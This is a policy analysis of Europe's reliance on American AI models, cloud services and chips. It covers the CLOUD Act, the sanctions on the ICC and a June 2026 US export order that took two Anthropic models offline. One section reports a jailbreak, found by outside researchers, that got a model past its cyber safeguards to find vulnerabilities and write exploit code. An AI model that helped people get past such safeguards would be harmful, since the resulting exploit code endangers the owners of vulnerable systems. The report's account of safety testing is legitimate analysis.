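A comparison of countries suggests that a lack of AI regulation isn't enough to produce frontier companies without capital and compute. Britain has no general AI law, Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, and Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties, yet none of them has produced a domestically owned company at the frontier. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass security reviews before they offer many chatbots to the public, and it is still second only to the United States in frontier AI. China's case doesn't prove that regulation is harmless, because the country also differs in other ways, such as having a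 huge market that is largely closed to American models.

Regulation probably explains a small part of the gap. The rules that matter most may be those for building data centres, connecting them to the grid and investing across borders, though these rules get less attention than the AI Act.

### What helps followers catch up

Any given level of AI ability gets cheaper over time, which helps rivals compete with the leaders. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% within 20 months of GPT-4's release, while also making the model better and faster. The 2025 AI Index found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (short pieces of text) between November 2022 and October 2024.

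Training has become more efficient as well. Korinek estimated that the effective compute behind leading models, which includes gains from better methods, was growing tenfold a year, according to the summary of a 2024 talk in Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025). If physical compute grew 4.1-fold, better methods contributed a factor of about 2.4. Computing power per dollar also rose by about a third each year. Together, these gains would cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability by a factor of roughly 3.2 a year. The hypothetical $5 billion model would cost about $1.6 billion to reproduce after one year and $500 million after two.

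These improvements are why many laboratories passed the original GPT-4 so quickly. They do much less to help anyone reach the frontier, because the leaders use the same improvements to train better models. A follower must either match the leaders' budgets or find a method they don't have, and the large laboratories can usually copy a new method soon after it is published.

Distillation lets a follower save even more. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which avoids much of the work of producing good answers itself. In 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca this way for under $600, using a small open-weight Meta model and answers from an OpenAI model. Alpaca was a decent chatbot but clearly weaker than the best models. A distilled model mostly gains abilities that the original model already has, and the original model's owner can restrict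 access or ban the practice, as OpenAI does in its terms of use. A European laboratory that relied on distillation would still depend on American models.

Open weights have the largest effect for users. In the formula, somebody else has paid F, so a French hospital or company pays only c and the cost of its own machines. According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta gave its weights away because it was late to language models, competition had pushed the price of its model to zero, and free models did not undercut its main business, advertising. A company may abandon this strategy once it believes it can sell its best model.

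Open weights and distillation keep followers within months of the frontier and make older abilities almost free. None of these forces has yet let a developer stay at the frontier on a small budget. They would matter more if scaling stopped producing better models, because the frontier would no longer advance while followers caught up. A shortage of good training text could stop scaling from working, though Korinek thinks that artificially generated data and more efficient methods could keep progress going.

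AI tools could also widen the gap again. Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023 that if models became able to improve themselves, even gradually, progress would be fast and sustained, and only companies that invested even more up front would keep their lead. Developers already use their own models to write code and run experiments. Rivals can buy many of the same tools after release, so a leader's advantage comes mainly from the months when only it can use its newest model. This advantage would be much larger if the leader, or its government, kept the best models from foreign customers altogether.

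## What do countries risk by relying on American cloud, chips and models?

Countries that rely on American technology run three main risks. US authorities may obtain their data, a service may stop without warning, and leaving a supplier may cost so much that customers have to accept worse terms. Interruption is the most serious risk for frontier AI, because no European court or regulator can restore a model whose weights only an American company holds. Encryption and local operators protect better against data requests than against interruption, and chips that a country already owns keep working if new supplies stop.

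### Weaponised interdependence

Some networks have a few hubs with far more connections than the other points, partly because newcomers gain most from joining what everyone else already uses. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argued in *Weaponized interdependence* that a state with power over such a hub can gather information from what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or deny others access to it (the chokepoint effect).

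One of their cases is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records, some of which were on servers in Virginia. In 2018, SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, although the EU opposed those sanctions. Having its headquarters near Brussels didn't protect SWIFT, because it could not risk being sanctioned by the United States itself.

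The state needs legal authority over the hub, and laws and agencies that let it act. In their other case, the internet, Farrell and Newman found that American agencies collected a great deal of information but were less well equipped to cut countries off. Washington can now use sanctions and export controls to cut off access to cloud services, chips and models. New Paradigms Forum's *Weaponized Interdependence, U.S. Economic Statecraft, and Chinese Grand Strategy* counts today's hyperscalers among the hubs and stresses exit costs, which can leave users with no real alternative.

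The theory explains what a government could do, but is much less useful for predicting whether it will. Every time a government uses a hub to cut off a customer, it gives other customers a reason to pay for an alternative, and Farrell and Newman themselves warned about overuse. A government thinking about the long term would therefore use this power rarely, but one in the middle of a trade dispute may not think that far ahead.

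### Data: the CLOUD Act

In 2013, US prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress settled the question in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule, by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. The act requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are.

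To get the contents of emails or files under the CLOUD Act, prosecutors normally have to persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. They then serve the warrant on the provider, and a court can forbid the provider to tell its customer. The provider can object, and the Act gives it a specific ground if disclosure would break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The EU began negotiating one in 2019 but still had none at the end of 2025, so a provider with customers in the EU had to rely on the judge's general discretion. Article 48 of the GDPR does not recognise foreign court orders without an international agreement behind them, so the provider may have to break either American or EU law.

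Intelligence agencies have separate powers under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which has allowed them to make American providers hand over foreigners' communications without a warrant for each person.

On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. He said he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement, but that it had never happened. American authorities do have the legal power to demand such data, though Microsoft's record suggests that they seldom use it on European public bodies.

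The danger of using an AI service depends heavily on what data the supplier keeps. If the developer that serves the hypothetical hospital in Lyon deletes each patient record as soon as it returns the summary, it has little to hand over. A warrant could cover those records if the developer stores requests for a month to check for misuse. The deletion clause in the contract may protect patients more than the server's location does. Patients are unlikely targets, but a trade ministry that uses an American model to draft its position on tariffs has more reason to worry, mainly about intelligence agencies.

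American companies reply that other governments claim similar powers. In September 2025, a Canadian court upheld an order for the French cloud company OVHcloud to hand over data stored outside Canada. Since August 2026, the EU's e-evidence regulation has let a prosecutor in one member state demand data from any provider that serves the EU market, wherever the data is stored. These examples weaken the complaint that the CLOUD Act is uniquely aggressive. But American companies hold far more of the world's data than European or Canadian ones do, so the same legal power gives the US government access to much more.

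### Interruption: the prosecutor's email

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister. The sanctions barred American people and companies from providing services to the Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, the first official listed. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

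Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been in contact with the Court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, but declined to explain exactly how that had happened. In June it told the New York Times that it had since changed its policies, and that four ICC judges whom the US had just sanctioned had kept their accounts.

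On either account, a senior official in the Netherlands lost his work email because of a decision in Washington. If Microsoft's version is right, a company has some room to protect its customers, at least when the sanctions name individuals. It would have much less room if Washington sanctioned the whole Court, as American officials considered doing later in 2025. Without waiting for such sanctions, the Court confirmed in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state.

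Services other than email are also at risk. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the Court whom the US sanctioned in August 2025, told Le Monde that American companies such as Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts.

In April 2025, Microsoft promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations, and to write this promise into its contracts with European governments. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. These commitments are useful, but a company normally has to obey an order while challenging it, unless a judge suspends the order. A hospital could lose service for weeks even if Microsoft eventually won.

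The sanctions on the Court affected a handful of people whom Washington regarded as opponents. The export-control order of June 2026, after which Anthropic suspended two models, also affected ordinary customers.

### Lock-in: why customers stay

American companies have taken a growing share of Europe's cloud market even as European governments have talked more about sovereignty. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that European providers' share had fallen from 29% in 2017 to 15%, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70%. European providers' revenue tripled over that period, but the market grew about sixfold. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had about 2% each.

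Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider each year. Switching involves a fee for moving data out, but most of the cost is usually labour. Suppose a ministry stores a million gigabytes with an American provider. At five cents per gigabyte, moving the data out would cost $50,000. Employing 20 engineers for a year at $120,000 each to rewrite software that uses the provider's own databases and login systems would add $2.4 million. The EU's Data Act bans switching charges from January 2027, but in this example that would remove only the $50,000 fee.

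Models are easier to replace. A company can often switch developers by changing a few lines of code, though it has to retest its prompts. But the other frontier models are also American, so switching would still leave a European customer exposed to decisions by the US government.

### Chips and the rule that split the EU

A cut-off of chips would take longer to hurt, because data centres could keep using the Nvidia processors they had already bought. Anyone trying to train frontier models would still fall behind quickly. If leading laboratories keep increasing their training compute about fourfold a year, a cluster that matched theirs today would have about a sixteenth of their computing power in two years. Changing supplier is hard, because developers have written much of their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and the main alternative for most buyers, AMD, is also American.

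The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, showed how Washington could ration chips. It divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including the other six G7 members, could buy with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Every other country faced a limit of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, a quarter of the number in xAI's Colossus cluster, with exceptions for small orders and for companies that the US government had approved.

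Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top group, while the other 17, including Poland, Portugal, Austria and Greece, were in the limited one. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that the whole EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. The division made little sense in a single market, where a Polish company can rent computing power in Germany.

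The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department argued that it would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. The withdrawal suggests that commercial and diplomatic interests restrained Washington, and Nvidia had lobbied hard against the limits. But close military allies such as Poland had come within days of being subject to a quota they had no part in setting, and a new American administration removed it for its own reasons.

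### What "sovereign" clouds and encryption solve

American cloud companies now sell products that they call sovereign. These differ mainly in who runs the service and who owns the operator:

| Arrangement | Who runs it | Could a US warrant obtain the data? | If the American company had to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American cloud in Europe | The American company | Yes | The service could stop at once |
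| AWS European Sovereign Cloud, in Germany | Amazon's German subsidiaries | Probably, because Amazon owns them | Amazon says it can run separately from the company's other systems |
| S3NS, in France | A subsidiary of Thales, using Google's technology | Much less likely | It could continue, but without new updates |
| European cloud with open-source software | A European company | Only if the company is under US jurisdiction | It could continue, but might struggle to buy new chips |

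The French approach goes further because its SecNumCloud security label limits how much of a cloud operator non-European companies can own. S3NS, which runs Google's software, received the label in December 2025. This arrangement largely deals with the CLOUD Act, since Google doesn't control the data. It does less to reduce technological dependence, because if Google stopped supplying the software, S3NS would have to keep running a version that gradually became outdated and less secure.

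None of these arrangements lets customers keep a closed frontier model permanently. An operator in France or Germany can host one only while the model's American developer and the US government allow it.

Encryption can help protect data, and works best for stored files. If the customer encrypts its files and keeps the keys, a cloud company that receives a warrant can hand over only unreadable text. But a model needs readable text to summarise a patient's record. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, could not find an effective technical safeguard for cloud services that need data in readable form.

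Newer chips partly address this with confidential computing, which decrypts data only inside a protected part of the processor that the cloud company's staff cannot read. The customer then has to trust the chip's designer, usually another American company, and researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in such protections. Computing directly on encrypted data is possible but far too slow for large models. Encryption also does not prevent interruptions, so a hospital that holds its own keys can still lose the service.

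### Could Europe retaliate?

Europe also controls an essential part of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC needs them to make Nvidia's best processors, so without ASML the American AI industry would eventually run short of new chips.

This leverage is harder to use than it sounds. Chipmakers already own many ASML machines, which would keep working for some time, though the machines need ASML's engineers and spare parts. Withholding new machines would also reduce Europe's own supply of chips and deprive ASML of its largest customers. The Dutch government decides on export licences, so other EU governments would have to persuade it to take that risk. ASML makes the light source for these machines in San Diego, which gives Washington leverage over the company. The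 United States has already used its influence to keep ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China.

Europe's market gives it broader leverage. Alphabet earned about 29% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and an American company that lost European governments' trust could lose much more than a few contracts. Under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, the EU can restrict access to public contracts or trade in services when a foreign government uses economic pressure to force a policy change. But a cloud or model cut-off can take effect within hours, while the EU can impose these restrictions only after the Commission has investigated, governments have agreed that coercion took place, and the EU has tried negotiating.

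These forms of leverage probably deter a long, general cut-off more than a brief or narrow one. Washington would lose much more by driving all of Europe away from American suppliers than by sanctioning a few judges or delaying access to a new model.

### The European Central Bank's position

The European Central Bank (ECB) wants European companies to adopt AI quickly despite these risks, while reducing the dependence. Its president, Christine Lagarde, spoke about both aims in Vienna in September 2026 (ECB, *A new age of capital*, 2026). She expects AI to screen goods at borders, direct trains, monitor hospital patients and clear bank payments within a few years, according to InfoCom's *Η Ευρώπη χρειάζεται δική της υποδομή AI, λέει η Κριστίν Λαγκάρντ* (2026). A supplier that withdrew access would then disrupt every sector at once, and the supplier's government could use that threat in negotiations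 over tariffs or digital taxes.

Lagarde proposes that Europe have models that are "good enough" for most tasks and run on European infrastructure. If a hospital loses its American model but has a slightly weaker one ready to take over, its summaries get worse for a while instead of stopping. A threat to cut off American models would then be much weaker, provided that Europe also has the machines to run the replacements. Lagarde warned that Europe already has too few data centres for its own needs, and that the shortfall could grow more than sixfold within a decade. She also pointed out that European pension funds hold large amounts of American technology shares and would suffer if prices fell.

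The bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, took up the argument in a conference speech in Paris on 4 December, published as *The AI opportunity for the euro area and the ECB* (ECB, 2026). ECB staff estimate that fast and broad adoption could add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to the euro area's productivity growth over the next decade (CNA, *AI adoption could boost euro zone productivity sharply, ECB's Vujcic says*). That is a large addition to recent growth of 0.5% to 0.6% a year. Slower adoption would roughly halve the gain (Stanciuc, 2026, *ECB’s Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity*), leaving productivity about 1.5% to 2% lower after ten years than it would be with faster adoption.

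This is the ECB's main argument against waiting for European suppliers. Its weakness is that faster adoption also makes an interruption more damaging, as Vujčić recognised. He cited the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models and warned that such an interruption could be extremely harmful, according to dnoticias.pt's *IA pode adicionar até 0,4 pontos anuais à produtividade da zona euro* (2026). He therefore wants Europe to build the infrastructure to develop, train and run AI "on its own terms", without expecting to produce every part of the supply chain itself. He also said the digital euro, the ECB's planned electronic currency, would be a means of payment that outsiders could not switch off. In February, his colleague Cipollone (2026) argued in *Europe and monetary sovereignty* that Europeans can no longer outsource functions critical to their security and prosperity, particularly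 in payments and finance.

The ECB applies some of this caution to itself. Its AI systems process and store their data in the European Union, and staff check everything the systems produce, according to Vujčić's speech, reported in EconoTimes' *ECB's Vujčić says AI could lift euro area productivity growth* (2026). About 4,700 people use the bank's secure environment for language models, which has handled more than 1.7 million requests this year. Keeping data in the EU helps European regulators supervise how the bank and its suppliers handle it. As with the hospital's records in Frankfurt, though, US authorities could still demand the data if an American company handles it.

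## What happened when Washington cut foreign access to two models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had blocked the technique that worried officials and promised to work more closely with the government. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

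### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public, with strong protections against misuse for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and agencies use its models to find and fix weaknesses in software. Glasswing had begun in April with an earlier version of Mythos that Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release.

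At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The letter arrived at 11:21 pm Paris time, so European businesses lost the models while most of their offices were closed.

In a letter obtained by Bloomberg, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" wherever they were, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026, reprinting Bloomberg's report). The term covered a French engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, and some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it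 could not check nationality quickly enough, so it had to disable both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic objected in public but negotiated instead of suing, and its technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were to get access, all of them American. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models.

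| Dates | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with wider access under discussion |

As a condition of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to a Reuters account of the letter carried by the German broadcaster DW. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also offered government evaluators early access to its most capable models and significant computing power for testing.

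Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick described the work with Anthropic as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a much broader goal than fixing a software flaw. None of the reported conditions gives foreign customers or their governments a say in when Washington may cut them off again.

### The security dispute

Lutnick's letter did not explain what was wrong with the models, but Anthropic, press reports and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, did. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's warning was hard to dismiss because the company is one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers.

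According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only when the company refused. He claimed the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) compares this account with Anthropic's in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, and the two differ on almost every important fact.

Anthropic maintained that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could reproduce the exploit code for one. These included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, so a hostile intelligence service could have got the same help without Fable. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling models over narrow ones would stop new releases across the industry.

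This answers Amazon's examples well, but it doesn't fully address the worry behind them. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and only the safeguards separate Fable 5 from it. Officials who learned that one safeguard had failed could reasonably ask what else might get through. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the British government's AISI, had not produced a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

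Anthropic made a modest fix by training a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that the filter would also refuse more harmless programming requests.

### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules and normally consults the public before changing them. But it can also send a company a private "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to get a licence for certain exports.

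Commerce had mostly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published in the online law journal Just Security before the order's text became public, found the method familiar but the order's breadth unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national anywhere. The article also asked why Commerce had chosen only Anthropic's models.

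Lutnick gave two legal grounds. Commerce can set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for the second ground, but finds no precedent for using it to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

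A more basic doubt is whether giving someone access to an online model is an export at all. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Giving a foreign engineer the weights of Anthropic's Mythos 5 would probably count, but an ordinary user receives only the model's answers.

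Commerce's past practice weakens its position. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use. The bill would have been unnecessary if existing law covered such use.

Commerce could answer that a foreign rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws a close parallel with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not cover the machine-readable version of a program, even though a determined engineer can work back from it towards the source code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing the program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should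 make giving access to a model one.

Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument for the government, that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build, for example, a cyberattack tool. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it is a weak basis for an order that also stopped a hospital in Lyon from summarising patient records, unless the safeguards were too poor to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

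Members of Congress also questioned the process. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick 12 questions, including whether he had carried out the consultation that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies and whether other models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

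One customer, an American company called Legion LegalTech with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so a court no longer had an urgent reason to decide whether using a model is an export. The next company to receive such a letter will face much the same legal uncertainty.

### Who lost access

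Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. Most could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, the model they had probably used the week before. Software that switched to the newest model automatically ran into trouble, as Greenberg Traurig warned. If the hospital in Lyon had set up its system that way, its summaries could have stopped on Friday night until someone on staff chose another model.

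The loss of Mythos 5 mattered more to security teams because the model could find weaknesses that other models missed. Foreign partners in Glasswing lost it along with American ones. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, which Anthropic offered in early June and the order took away days later. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among the bodies affected. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but it too was a foreign organisation under the order.

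American defenders also seem to have had a better substitute. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that some domestic Glasswing partners kept the earlier version of Mythos throughout the shutdown. The gap widened on 26 June, and for at least four days a German employee of an approved American bank could use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in the bank's systems, while a German bank could not.

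By 14 June, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals had asked Lutnick to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The suspension deprived defenders of one of their best tools, while attackers who had other tools could still use them.

### Europe negotiates with the White House

The European Commission said on 14 June that it was assessing the practical consequences of the cutoff. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, as The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported. The next day, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). Both were asking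 for Europe to be exempted as a trusted ally, and neither threatened retaliation.

The Commission then held talks with the White House about restoring access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) points out that the EU had to negotiate with the government that could switch the model off, not just with its developer. Leaders also discussed a trusted-partner scheme at the G7 summit in Évian that week, which Lutnick attended with President Trump.

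Despite their political differences, Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, the French far-right leader Jordan Bardella and the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders all amplified calls for AI sovereignty, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026). European experts saw the order as a warning but disagreed about how to respond.

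### OpenAI's limited release

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch.

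OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The same day, Lutnick approved the partial return of Mythos 5. In its announcement, OpenAI said the limited preview was a response to the government's request and promised a general release within weeks. It also objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", as Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

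This restriction made almost everybody wait, including most Americans. Yet it may matter more to foreign customers in the long run. Legion could challenge Lutnick's order in court, but when a company agrees to a private request, its customers have no government order to challenge.

### Emergency, quarrel or licensing system?

The case for the order as an emergency measure is that officials had a credible warning and no law designed for the problem. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out this view from an export lawyer's position. On this view, if a jailbreak might give foreigners a dangerous tool, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had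 raised the matter with the White House.

The export order only partly fits this account. An export control would not stop an American criminal from using the same jailbreak as a Russian spy. Lutnick also cited a risk from countries such as China and Russia but restricted people from every allied country. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, then came back before Fable 5. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the models, but it is strange if their main concern was a weakness in Fable's safeguards.

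Others saw the cutoff as part of a dispute between the US government and one company, Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully automated killing or mass domestic surveillance, and in February the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out. In August, Judge Rita Lin found the supply-chain designation unlawful and wrote that national security was not a "blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

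Lin's ruling shows that one part of the administration had treated Anthropic unlawfully, but it did not concern the Commerce Department's order. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. That was good evidence of a grudge at the time, but the government's request to OpenAI ten days later weakened it. Hostility may still explain why the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes and threatened it with prosecution, but talked to OpenAI before its launch.

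The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank critical of the president, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government has taken control of frontier releases without asking Congress. Trump's executive order of 2 June invited developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline. OpenAI then agreed to a request to delay its own release and waited for approval. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework for these reviews but did not publish it. The think tank concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

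Kessler's answer to Congress makes the process hard to call voluntary. Asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, he said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they ignore the voluntary route. His answer weakens the defense that no rule requires a developer to apply for anything and that companies have good reasons of their own to let the government test dangerous models.

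The licensing argument therefore explains the events best, and it doesn't rule out a real emergency on 12 June. The term "licensing" may even be too generous, because an ordinary licensing system has published standards, deadlines and a way to appeal. A German company has none of these to help it find out whether it will have the next American model on launch day.

### American customers lost access too

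For two weeks, American users lost access to the two models just as European users did. The order is therefore poor evidence that Washington wanted to put pressure on Europe, and no European leader had to make a trade concession to end it. It is also a weak guide to the harm a long interruption would do, because older American models kept working throughout.

The case is much stronger evidence about control. Neither contracts nor local data centres kept the models running for customers abroad. European governments could only ask for access, and the partial release of 26 June put American organisations first.

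American customers' losses probably helped to end the order quickly, because a cut-off that hurts voters and companies at home does an administration more political damage than one that hurts only foreigners. Rozenshtein thought the government had reason to settle because a long ban on a frontier model could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry.

That protection depended on Anthropic having no reliable way to sort its users by nationality in June. The company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship and nationality data, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. If Anthropic and its rivals build nationality checks into their services, Washington could cut off foreign users next time without affecting American customers.

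## What does the United States want from its allies in AI?

The US government wants its allies to build on American AI, keep Chinese technology out of their systems and stop regulating American companies in ways it considers unfair. It also reserves the right to decide who may use the most powerful American models and chips. Allies get good products and some protection against dependence on China, but Washington does not guarantee that their access will last.

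### The strategy of July 2025

In his statement at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan offers complete American AI systems to countries that join "America's AI Alliance" and proposes wider export controls to keep the technology from adversaries, according to PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*.

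*Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order Trump signed on 23 July 2025, commits the United States to getting American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide and to reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Trump objects to dependence on China, and the order is intended to increase reliance on American suppliers.

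The order also tells the Secretary of State to look for foreign regulations that make American products less competitive, and to help partner countries adopt "pro-innovation" rules. This makes European digital law an issue in American export policy as well as in trade negotiations.

### How the American AI Exports Program works

Under the order, the Commerce Department set up the American AI Exports Program. (The administration now often says "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, so recent announcements use the name American SI Exports Program.) A group of companies, called a consortium, assembles a "full-stack" package, and American officials promote it to foreign buyers. The package has five layers, which differ from Jensen Huang's because they leave out energy and list data and security separately. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals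 for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the conditions:

| Layer | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers, cloud and networks | At least 51% of the hardware's value should come from manufacturing in the United States |
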